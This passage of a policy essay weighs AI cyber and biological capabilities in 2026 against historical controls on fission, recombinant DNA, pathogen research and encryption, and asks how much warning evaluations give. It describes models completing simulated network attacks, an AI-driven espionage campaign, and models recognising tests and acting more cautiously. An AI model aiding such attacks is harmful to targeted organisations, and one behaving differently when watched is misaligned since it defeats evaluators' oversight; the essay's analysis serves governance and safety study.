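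Companies patch faster when they own the code. In three weeks, users of Claude Security, a scanning product for businesses, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities with Claude Opus 4.7. Any business could buy that model, so it is hard to credit exclusive access with everything that improved in 2026. The buffer had already ended for flaws that a public model could find, and companies gained mainly by starting to look for them.

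In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) calls the launch a "fantastic PR move" and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He also objects that Anthropic asks people to trust it while withholding the details. In independent tests, Mythos did better than other models at carrying out attacks, but that is a different skill from finding vulnerabilities. If Schneier is right that Mythos is no better at finding them, defenders never had the head start Anthropic described, and attackers could have been searching with other models all along.

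VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a still lower count of fixes. The company, which sells information about vulnerabilities, found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings and called the result a "staggering failure". The dashboard's 629 is the better figure for patches, since the ledger reveals a flaw's details only after its disclosure period ends. VulnCheck also compares its 217 with all 37,966 candidates, most of which no maintainer had yet received. Its stronger evidence is that the ledger gained nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes between September and November, while the number marked as duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that other people find and fix the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait, and an attacker could find them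 too.

VulnCheck knew of attackers exploiting only two of 442 publicly catalogued flaws that it credited to Anthropic. That could mean the flaws were of little use to attackers, or that defenders fixed the useful ones in time. The figure is very weak evidence about the thousands of unpublished flaws.

Anthropic changed the programme as these problems appeared. It relaxed the confidentiality terms that partners had asked for in the original agreements, as ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reported, so that partners could warn other companies, governments and the public. In August it promised $35 million in credits for open-source security and began giving business customers the results of scans by Mythos 5 without direct access to the model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). Sharing only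 the results lets more defenders benefit without giving each of them a tool that could also attack. In October the company opened three levels of access to security professionals who qualified.

It also started a scanning service that open-source projects could join. By November, the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as minor flaws and not yet judged the other nine. More money for scanning will not help much if the same few volunteers must read every result. Paying reviewers and people who write patches would address the shortage more directly, and Anthropic had begun to support some of this work through an open-source security foundation.

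A patch also doesn't protect users until they install it. The dashboard counts a flaw as patched when the project releases a fix, which may be long before a hospital updates the machines that run the software. Until then, attackers can study the fix to learn where the old version is weak. The analyst firm Gartner, quoted by ITPro, warned that the time attackers need to turn a patch into an attack had collapsed.

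## When earlier dual-use technologies were brought under control

Proposals for governing AI often copy an older arrangement. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, gives examples such as the suggestion by OpenAI's Sam Altman of an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and calls to suspend some AI research, which resemble a pause that biologists once imposed on themselves. Dual-use technologies are a closer match for AI than tobacco and fossil fuels, which supporters of early action cite, because those industries were already doing harm. The four technologies below have histories long enough to compare.

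The table gives the same five dates for each technology. A warning counts as credible if it came from people who understood the technique and named a specific danger. A demonstration is the first time somebody showed that the technique worked, whether or not it hurt anyone. Restraint can be voluntary, while a rule is binding if someone who breaks it could lose a grant, a licence or their freedom. A technology is widely available once a skilled person can get it without a government's permission.

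| | Nuclear fission | Recombinant DNA | Enhanced pathogens | Encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First credible warning | Early 1939 | Summer 1971 | 2004 | Mid-1970s |
| First demonstration | December 1942 (chain reaction); July 1945 (bomb) | Late 1972 | September 2011 | 1976 |
| First restraint | 1940: US journals hold back papers | July 1974: voluntary pause | January 2012: voluntary pause | From 1979: researchers accept some review |
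| First binding rule | By 1942: wartime secrecy; August 1946: Atomic Energy Act | June 1976: conditions on US grants | March 2012: review by US funding agencies; October 2014: funding pause | Before 1976: arms-export rules |
| Wide availability | Never: ten states have built bombs | Mid-1970s, for molecular biologists | Mid-2012, for specialists who read the papers | 1991, as free software |

The date when controls began explains little on its own about how well they worked. What each government was trying to control mattered at least as much. The United States had rules covering encryption before anyone published the public-key method, yet encryption was where control failed most completely. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons came 23 years after the first bomb and worked better than many officials had expected.

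### Nuclear fission

In January 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard, who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction more than five years earlier, learned that chemists in Germany had split the uranium atom. A bomb would be possible only if each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms. Szilard asked the few groups that could measure this to keep the answer secret. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris declined and published its results in March and April. By the end of April, scientists in Germany had written to their government about a possible new explosive.

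Szilard's campaign failed because any one group could defeat it by publishing. American journals began holding back fission papers in 1940, but by then the main idea was public. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that the Americans had stopped publishing on fission, concluded from this that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

Wartime secrecy was much stricter, and the US government could enforce it because it paid nearly everyone involved. But spies helped the Soviet Union develop its own bomb, which it tested in 1949. Vermeer points out that nobody can reverse the loss of a nuclear secret, and that a dedicated research programme can reach the same result without stealing anything.

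Governments found it easier to control nuclear material. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either took enormous government-owned plants that foreigners could look for. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 gave a new commission ownership of all fissionable material in the United States. That June, the American delegate Bernard Baruch had proposed to the United Nations that an international authority take charge of dangerous nuclear activities everywhere, after which the United States would give up its bombs. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed.

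The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty therefore came late, but it regulated something scarce. President Kennedy had predicted that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. According to Vermeer, only ten have ever built or acquired them, although dozens could, and South Africa later dismantled its arsenal. Still, more countries got the bomb during the delay. Only one had it in 1946, but by 1968 five had openly tested one, and the treaty let them keep their weapons.

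### Recombinant DNA

Biologists discussed the dangers of recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, before anyone had made it. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, about eighty people at a summer school in Sicily in 1971 discussed the hazards of genetic engineering until midnight. The biochemist Paul Berg had just lectured on combining DNA from a bacterial virus with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours. Lukiw (2023), in *A tribute to Dr. Paul Berg (1926–2023)*, dates the report of the first recombinant molecule by Berg's laboratory to late 1972.

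Scientists feared that bacteria carrying such DNA might escape and cause cancer in people. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes a letter that Berg and his colleagues published on 26 July 1974, asking researchers to stop two kinds of experiment. One put resistance genes into bacteria that lacked that type of resistance. The other linked genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and pass on. By Berg's later account, every academic and industrial laboratory observed the pause.

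About 140 people, including lawyers, journalists and officials, met at Asilomar in California on 24–27 February 1975. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, they agreed that researchers should consider containment when they design an experiment, and that the strength of containment should match the estimated risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the work, issued guidelines in June 1976. From 1978 it relaxed the guidelines in stages, as experiments multiplied and the feared organisms did not appear.

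Control was possible because few laboratories could do the work and many of them depended on public grants. The pause also covered only two kinds of experiment and lasted only seven months, and the letter that announced it called for the meeting that would end it. Since the guidelines were conditions on grants, NIH could loosen them without a new law. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biohazards while "removing red tape for low-risk research". Ball's warning that early rules shape later ones fits this history because the framework lasted half a century, although its heaviest burdens were lifted within a few years.

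The pause in recombinant DNA research is weaker evidence for early action on dual-use capabilities than its reputation suggests. The feared harm never appeared, so nobody knows whether the pause prevented a disaster or only delayed safe research. The scientists were also trying to prevent accidents. Vermeer doesn't class the recombinant DNA of that period as dual-use, and treats weapons as a separate subject.

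The Soviet Union sent five scientists to Asilomar, and they joined the consensus. The treaty banning biological weapons took effect a month later, on 26 March 1975, as *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) points out. The Soviet government had signed it but was secretly building a weapons programme that would use the new genetics. The pause had restrained people who wanted to avoid harm, and they are much easier to restrain than people who want a weapon.

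### Experiments that make pathogens more dangerous

A gain-of-function experiment gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Most such work is harmless, and the dispute is about experiments that could make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. Supporters argue that these experiments show which natural mutations to watch for. Critics answer that researchers could learn as much from safer methods, and that an accident could start a pandemic.

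In 2004 a committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink identified seven kinds of experiment that deserved review. A federal advisory board proposed an oversight system in June 2007. According to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, the proposal had still not received an official response in late 2011.

By then the danger had become concrete. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* describes how Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist, told a conference in September 2011 that his team had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had gotten similar results. The US government had funded both. About 60% of the people known to have caught H5N1 from birds had died.

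The advisory board recommended in December that the journals leave out the methods. It later reversed itself, and both papers had appeared in full by June 2012. Meanwhile, the two lead researchers and 37 colleagues agreed to a 60-day pause on work likely to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, and the pause lasted a year (*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). A White House policy on dual-use research came out on 29 March 2012, during the dispute (Holtcamp, *One Study, Two Paths*, 2012).

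Stronger measures followed accidents in government laboratories that were unrelated to the ferret experiments. In October 2014 the government paused funding for selected work on influenza, SARS and MERS. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), the pause affected 18 projects, seven of which later received exemptions. Guidance in January 2017 allowed agencies to resume funding if they reviewed proposals first. According to the same report, only the Department of Health and Human Services set up such a review.

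A broader policy from 2024 was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The day before, President Trump signed *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), an order that gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy. They missed the deadline, and the replacement took 441 days. In 2025, while the replacement was still pending, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH told the magazine Reason that there was no practical reason for the delay.

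That replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, is dated 20 July 2026. It bars federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, which it defines by seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible, together with possible serious consequences for society. An independent body must review work that might produce one of these outcomes. Agencies have 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to issue their own guidance, and a funding suspension that began in 2025 continues at least until then. The policy does not ban privately funded work, and it acknowledges that stopping all such research would require a new statute. By one estimate, a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector.

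*New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (Wain-Hobson, 2026) supports the ban and notes that most of the ban's seven categories were already in the Fink report. People therefore knew roughly what to regulate 22 years before the government prohibited funding for it. In the meantime, the government mostly acted when an alarming event made people with the power to act take more notice of the risk.

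The categories were known but still hard to apply. In one NIH-funded project, researchers in Wuhan put spike proteins from eight coronaviruses into another bat coronavirus. Some critics say the 2014 pause should have covered this work, but NIH reportedly concluded that it did not meet the criteria. The new definitions have revived the problem. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) calls the line between dangerous and potentially dangerous research ambiguous, and warns that banning large areas of research will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

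Waiting did not settle the facts either. The Government Accountability Office audits federal programmes for Congress, and its report *High Risk Research* (2026) found broad consensus that the research can be hazardous, but no broad agreement on how far it has led directly to vaccines or treatments. No single body collects reports of laboratory accidents, so the chance of an escape is hard to estimate. Whether a laboratory accident caused the COVID-19 pandemic also remains in dispute, so it is unclear whether the restraints came far too late or were meant to prevent a harm that may never have occurred.

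The government has been able to control these experiments where it pays for them and someone has to handle a live virus, but it cannot recall the published methods. The public is still protected because reading a paper does not give someone the practical skill needed to repeat the work. A model that is good at laboratory troubleshooting matters partly because it could help supply that skill.

### Encryption

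Until the 1970s, encryption was almost entirely a government activity. Then computers gave companies a use for it, and in 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a public-key method, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, feared it would no longer be able to read them.

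The NSA tried and failed to stop the National Science Foundation from funding cryptography research. It then notified an engineers' association that a planned symposium would break the arms-export rules. Newspapers portrayed this as harassment of scientists, and Congress held hearings. In 1979 the agency tried discussing the problem in public, which worked better. Academics came to accept some national security review as legitimate, as long as it had limits.

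That agreement broke down as the market for encryption grew. The government treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, except for some products that kept a spare key for the authorities. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that gave strong encryption to anyone with a computer, and copies soon circulated abroad. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while the government held the keys. The public objected, a researcher found a way to bypass the government's access, and few people bought the devices.

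In 1996 the National Academies concluded that "the advantages of more widespread use of cryptography outweigh the disadvantages". Banks and online shops needed encryption by then, and American companies were losing sales to foreign ones. Courts also weakened the legal basis for the controls by ruling that publishing code can count as protected speech. The government lifted most of the restrictions in 2000.

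Vermeer thinks the controls very probably limited the global spread of strong encryption, although determined users could still get it. The delay may have helped the NSA, but outsiders cannot measure how much. The harm is easier to see. Although the policy was meant to protect national security, it made American systems easier to attack, because companies built weak "export-grade" encryption into their standards. Researchers were still finding the resulting security holes in 2015 and 2023.

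### Tucker's criteria of governability

Jonathan Tucker, a specialist in biological and chemical weapons, edited *Innovation, Dual Use, and Security* (2012), which identifies five characteristics that affect how easily governments can control a technology. Embodiment is the extent to which it consists of hardware, as opposed to information. Maturity is how far it has moved from the laboratory to the market. Convergence is how many different fields it combines. The other two are its rate of advance and its international diffusion, meaning how far it has spread between countries. A rough application to the four cases, at about the time of the first serious attempt at control, looks like this:

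| Criterion | Fission | Recombinant DNA | Enhanced pathogens | Encryption | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embodiment | Huge plants, scarce material | Living cells and laboratory skill | Live virus and laboratory skill | Mathematics and software | Advanced chips to train a model; weights that copy freely |
| Maturity | Experimental, then military | Experimental | Experimental | Experimental, then a mass product | On sale and still changing |
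| Convergence | Physics and heavy industry | Genetics and biochemistry | Virology and genetics | Mathematics and computing | Nearly every field that uses software |
| Rate of advance | Very fast in wartime | Fast | Steady | Fast, as computers improved | Very fast |
| International diffusion | Knowledge in several countries, bombs in one | Laboratories in several countries | A few specialised laboratories | Researchers and firms in many countries | Frontier in few companies, copies worldwide |

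Whether a technology was embodied in physical facilities or in information matches the outcomes best. Governments kept some control over uranium plants and virus laboratories, but largely lost control of neutron measurements, published methods and encryption code. How fast a technology was advancing and how widely it had spread match the outcomes less well, since recombinant DNA research was advancing quickly and had reached several countries when researchers paused it. A technology's maturity can help or hinder control, as Collingridge's dilemma implies.

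The criteria leave out how much people would lose from a restriction. A table in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Concluding Observations*, adapted partly from Tucker's work, describes the non-military uses of nuclear technology as limited, those of biology as extensive and those of information technology as unlimited. This helps explain why the encryption controls became harder to defend as more industries went online.

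Vermeer compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering on how serious the risks are, whether the technology is dual-use, how expensive it is to compete, and whether there are physical assets to control. He concludes that something like the nuclear regime might suit AI that is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on hardware that inspectors can track. If AI poses little danger, he concludes, governments could leave it largely to private standards bodies, as they did with the internet. For AI that is dangerous but cheap to build, he prefers the norms and trusted scientific bodies of genetic engineering, and he warns against aggressive controls like those on encryption.

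The same AI capability can move between these categories. When only a few companies with enormous computing clusters can train a model that finds software flaws, the capability resembles fission in the 1940s. Once people can download an equivalent model and run it on ordinary machines, it resembles encryption after 1991. A nuclear treaty could work so late because uranium plants stayed expensive for decades. If Toner is right about how fast a fixed AI capability gets cheaper, controls that depend on scarce hardware can work only if they take effect within a few years.

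### What four cases can support

Recombinant DNA is the best precedent for acting before proof, because scientists accepted a limited pause over a danger that nobody had demonstrated. Encryption is the best precedent for waiting, because officials acted on a forecast, misjudged how much the public would come to need the technology, and did lasting damage. Fission offers evidence for both approaches, with a useless early attempt at control in 1939, a lost opportunity in 1946 and a fairly successful late treaty. The pathogen case supports preparing in advance, but a government also left a prepared plan unused for four years. None of the four cases offers much evidence about using a head start to build defences.

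These cases are also a poor sample because they are famous, and historians rarely write about technologies that alarmed a few experts and then turned out to be harmless. If each of Tucker's five criteria is either favourable or unfavourable, there are 32 combinations (2⁵), and four cases can illustrate at most four of them. The effect of the controls is also uncertain. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but that could be partly luck.

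Adding even one case can change the lesson. Vermeer describes how biologists tried and failed to repeat their success of 1974. By 2013 scientists had CRISPR-Cas9, a precise tool for editing genes, and many soon called for a pause on changing human embryos in ways that children would inherit. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of edited babies anyway, in violation of his country's regulations. Other researchers had known about his work and had not stopped him. Vermeer attributes the difference partly to a larger field with more commercial interests, and partly to the fact that people can agree on laboratory safety more easily than on the ethics of changing future generations.

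Four cases are too few to establish a rule about when to start, but they do provide evidence against two simple ones. Early control is not always better, since the encryption rules came early and did not succeed. Control can also be useful when it comes late, as it was with the 1968 treaty. The cases give more support to the narrower claim that restraint lasts longer when it applies to something physical and when the people it binds accept the reason for it.

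### Where AI differs

Governments paid for the atomic bomb, and public grants paid for much of the biological research, so officials could attach conditions to money that scientists needed. Private companies fund frontier AI themselves, so a government that wants to restrain them must usually pass a law, use its position as a customer or persuade them. The pathogen policy has a similar weakness, because conditions on public grants don't reach privately funded research.

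AI companies also compete much harder than the biologists of 1974 did. Vermeer notes that when the Future of Life Institute published a letter in 2023 calling for a pause on AI development, even many of its signers ignored it. He thought AI researchers didn't agree about the risks as the biologists had, and that accounts of AI catastrophe were still too vague to bring them to agreement. He wrote this before Mythos gave governments a specific capability to worry about, so agreement may now be easier to reach on cyberattacks than on AI's wider dangers.

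Model weights can be copied as easily as encryption code, and Vermeer warns against any policy that depends heavily on controlling their distribution. But a model that stays on its developer's servers is easier to govern than PGP was, so the encryption precedent fits open-weight and stolen models much better than hosted ones.

Limits on plutonium inconvenience very few people, but withholding a general-purpose AI model deprives people in nearly every field of a useful tool. A developer can reduce this loss by blocking only the dangerous uses, if its safeguards can distinguish them from legitimate ones.

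The 2026 pathogen policy already addresses this overlap between AI and biology. Its funding ban applies to proposals to make a dangerous organism designed on a computer. For now, the ban does not cover purely computational work, including building models and designing novel organisms, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government lists as a concern. The White House will instead convene a group to monitor advances where AI and biology meet.

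## How much warning dangerous AI capabilities give

The first of Ball's conditions that would make waiting dangerous was a sudden leap in capability. If weaker forms of a capability come first, people get some warning. How much they can do with that warning depends on how early and how clear it is.

Warning of a dangerous capability can come in four ways. Experts may forecast the capability before any model has it. Testers may find it in an evaluation. A developer may announce that it can no longer rule the capability out, which means only that its tests no longer show the capability is absent. Finally, someone may use the capability to do harm.

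| Sign | Cyberattacks | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | May 2025: British officials expect AI to make attacks more frequent and effective by 2027 | Early 2025: OpenAI says its models are "on the cusp" of helping novices |
| Evaluation result | April 2026: a model completes a simulated 32-step attack | 2025: British testers find that AI helps non-experts write workable virus protocols |
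| Capability not ruled out | August 2026: OpenAI, for its model Astra | May 2025: Anthropic, for Claude Opus 4 |
| Incident | November 2025: Anthropic reports an espionage campaign run largely by AI | None publicly known |

The dates in both columns are out of order. Spies were using AI before any model could complete the simulated attack on its own. In biology, a developer could no longer rule out the danger as of May 2025, and nobody has since clearly shown whether it existed.

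### Cyber capability from forecast to attack

According to DCNN's *AI set to supercharge cyber threats by 2027*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) forecast in May 2025 that AI would make cyberattacks more frequent, more effective and harder to detect. The predicted increase in frequency came on time. O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reported that the NCSC saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026. The attackers ran software written for authorised security tests with cheap open-weight models, or with access bought from illegal resellers. They exploited no new flaws, but AI made the attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper.

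A forecast sixteen months ahead gave companies time to replace their most exposed systems, but it was too general for anyone to judge how fast to move. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to measure the pace of progress in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, using time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. Experts were timed on more than a third of the tasks, and AISI relied on estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, could complete 16-minute tasks 80% of the time.

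In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

These revisions matter to anyone planning a safeguard that takes years to put in place. A horizon of 16 minutes has to double about five times to reach eight hours, which takes more than three years at the first rate and just under two at the second. A government relying on the first estimate would have expected to finish a two-year safeguard with over a year to spare, but at the second rate it would have finished slightly late. Progress was faster than both estimates. By the spring of 2026, Mythos Preview was completing all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more, on every attempt.

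Six tasks are too few to show how far the newest models have advanced. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, so AISI cannot tell where the models would start to fail. The problem is common. Sarma and colleagues write that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning the best models score too high to be distinguished from one another. A benchmark can therefore stop measuring progress just as models become dangerous.

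The first serious incident came before any model could finish AISI's simulated network attack. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work in an espionage campaign. The group did not need a model that could complete an attack alone, because people chose the targets and could step in when the model got stuck. Evaluations of a model working alone can therefore fail to show when it becomes useful to a skilled attacker.

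### Why steady progress can look like a leap

AISI's simulated attack has 32 steps, from a first look at a company's network to taking control of it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never reached the end. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished three of its ten runs. A newer version of the same model finished six of ten in May.

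The later model completed moderately more steps than the earlier one, but it also posed a new danger because it could finish whole attacks. Part of this contrast comes from the way probabilities multiply over a long task. If an attack has 32 steps, a model succeeds at each with probability p, and one failure ends the run, the chance of finishing is p³². Suppose each generation of models fails half as often at each step as the one before.

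| Generation | Chance of failing at each step | Average steps completed | Chance of finishing all 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 10% | 9 | 3% |
| 3 | 5% | 15 | 19% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 22 | 44% |
| 5 | 1.25% | 26 | 67% |

The failure rate falls smoothly throughout. But an official who watches ten runs of each model and counts only finished attacks will probably see none from the first two generations, about two from the third and four from the fourth. Counting steps instead would let the official see the trend from the beginning.

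Real attacks don't fit the table's assumptions exactly, because a model can retry a failed step and some steps are much harder than others. Under those assumptions, a model that averages 16 steps should finish about one run in five, yet Opus 4.6 finished none. That may have been bad luck, but a few hard steps late in the attack would produce the same result. They would also make the leap sharper when a later model learned to do them. Partial progress is still worth recording, and AISI's data allow this because the 32 steps fall into nine milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026).

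A low completion rate can also be more dangerous than it looks, because an attacker doesn't need a reliable model if attempts are cheap and failure has no penalty. An attacker who runs the second-generation model against 1,000 similar networks would break into about 34 of them.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index and found Mythos roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The benchmarks mostly test whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos was much better at finding flaws, because companies began spending far more on looking for them at the same time, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws.

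So the leap was partly real, and it was large compared with the time it takes to put safeguards in place. If a government had relied on the trend to schedule a safeguard that takes six months to prepare, aiming to finish just as the capability was due, the capability would have arrived before work began.

### A test that was meant to last

As models mastered AISI's existing tests, the institute spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy. It simulates a company's network with much stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, the institute announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it. Both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time,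 according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

OpenAI had given some notice. On 7 August 2026, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. By the time OpenAI published *Path to Astra* on 1 September, 25 days later, it was treating the model as Critical.

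The models had advantages in Zero Energy that a criminal might not. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that a fault in the network let them start closer to their target than AISI had intended. The testers had turned off the models' safeguards and a Windows feature that protects stored passwords. Automated software guarded the machines, but no security team was watching. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. Astra was also hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading detection (52% against 51%), so an alert security team might have stopped it.

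Peter Haigh, a senior official at the NCSC, thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided. But he said the perfect scores did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. He expected open-weight models with comparable abilities to appear during 2027.

The failed prediction matters more than the perfect scores for judging how much warning to expect. AISI designs these tests and sees many models before the public does, yet it misjudged how long its own test would last. A government therefore cannot safely assume that its experts will foresee the next improvement.

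### Biology and the capability nobody could rule out

In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with a basic scientific education make a biological weapon. Steven Adler, who had led dangerous capability testing at OpenAI, called this a warning bell in *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?* (2025). He pointed out that the companies' testing teams had cleared all the earlier leading models. He expected other developers to reach the same point within months, including some that would publish their weights. OpenAI said in June that its own models were approaching a similar threshold, and it took precautions with ChatGPT Agent soon afterwards.

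An announcement that tests could not clear a model is stronger evidence of danger when the tests are good at clearing harmless models. Suppose that one in ten models at this level is dangerous, and that the tests clear no dangerous models and only half of the harmless ones. Failing to clear a model then raises the chance that it is dangerous from 10% to 18% (0.10 ÷ 0.55), so it is still probably harmless. If the tests have become so easy that they can't clear any new model, the chance stays at 10%, so the announcement is no evidence of danger.

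This makes the first such designation more informative than the tenth, especially now that Anthropic's models pass most of its quick biology tests. To get a clearer answer, testers can let the model attack a simulated network in cybersecurity, but in biology they have to watch people work in a laboratory.

A randomised trial asked 153 novices to carry out laboratory procedures of the kind needed to recreate a virus, some with help from language models and the others with only the internet. Of those who had a model's help, 5.2% completed the procedures, compared with 6.6% of the others, and the difference was not statistically significant. On its face, this is the best evidence that the alarm of 2025 was premature, because knowing what to do was evidently not enough for most novices to succeed.

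But those percentages represent about four people in one group and five in the other. Even if a model's help doubled the completion rate, a trial this small would miss the effect more than half the time. The result can rule out a very large uplift but not a moderate one.

As with the simulated attack, counting only the people who finish hides partial progress. Suppose a procedure has five stages and a novice has a 55% chance of passing each one. About 5% of novices will finish (0.55⁵). If a model raises the chance to 65% at every stage, the share who finish more than doubles, to about 12%. But in a group of 77, that is about nine people instead of four, a difference that chance alone could produce. Researchers would learn more by also recording how far each person got.

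AISI found a much larger effect at an earlier stage of the work. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write workable protocols for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. AISI's internal studies also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help.

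These findings are compatible with the trial's. Writing a protocol mostly requires knowledge, which models can readily supply, but carrying one out requires manual skill and the judgement to notice when cells look wrong, neither of which a written test measures. A novice with a good plan can still contaminate the sample. Success at some hard tasks also doesn't mean that many people can complete a whole series of them. How much a novice gains from a model therefore depends on which part of the work limits them, and someone who already has laboratory training might gain more.

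The trial used models from mid-2025, and no comparable trial of newer models seems to have been published. Any claim about whether current models give novices serious help in a laboratory is therefore an extrapolation.

### What evaluations leave out

Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave more cautiously, so testers may underestimate what it would do for a criminal. This error could become more common as models improve, since a more capable model is better able to notice the artificial details of a test. Testers can make their simulations more realistic or examine a model's reasoning for signs that it has recognised the test, but neither method can prove that it hasn't.

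An evaluation may also understate what a model can do, because attackers may use it better than the testers did. In its time-horizon tests, AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (the small units of text a model reads and writes) per task so that it can compare models over time. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. In the 32-step attack, Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, the most testers allowed. People also improve the software around a model after its release. For these reasons, AISI described its Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

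Developers also keep changing their existing models, so a reassuring test result in April can be out of date by May even if nobody has released a new model. The newer version of Mythos Preview finished twice as many runs of the 32-step attack as the April version. With only ten runs each, that difference could be chance, but the newer version also completed a second simulated attack that the April version had never finished.

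Public test results also appear some time after a company has the capability. Adler notes that OpenAI reportedly had something like o1, its first "reasoning" model, for some months before previewing it. Another company might have had a model as capable as Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without announcing it. Outsiders who count from the announcement will overestimate how much time is left before others catch up.

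Evaluations can also exaggerate the danger, as in Zero Energy, which has no security team. But that error gives defenders more time than they expected, while the errors described above give them less. Sarma and colleagues recommend watching several imperfect indicators continuously, because an annual assessment would be too slow if capabilities advance quickly. A government that followed time horizons, steps completed and reported attacks would be less likely to miss a change than one that relied on only one of them.

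### Which warnings people noticed

A warning is useful only if people who can act take it seriously, and the clearest evidence does not always get the most attention. Anton Leicht's *Against Wake-Up Calls* gives several reasons not to count on a shocking event to make governments act, though many people in AI policy expect one to.

Few people outside the field will hear about near-misses, such as a seller becoming suspicious and refusing to ship a pathogen that an AI agent has ordered. When an attack succeeds, investigators may discover AI's role only after public attention has moved on. A cyberattack that depended on AI can look like the work of an unusually skilled gang. Similarly, serious discussion of whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory began only years into the pandemic. The first AI incident to shock the public may also involve a lesser problem, such as a faked video that causes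 a stock market panic. Politicians would then take positions on AI with that problem in mind and be harder to persuade when a more serious one appeared.

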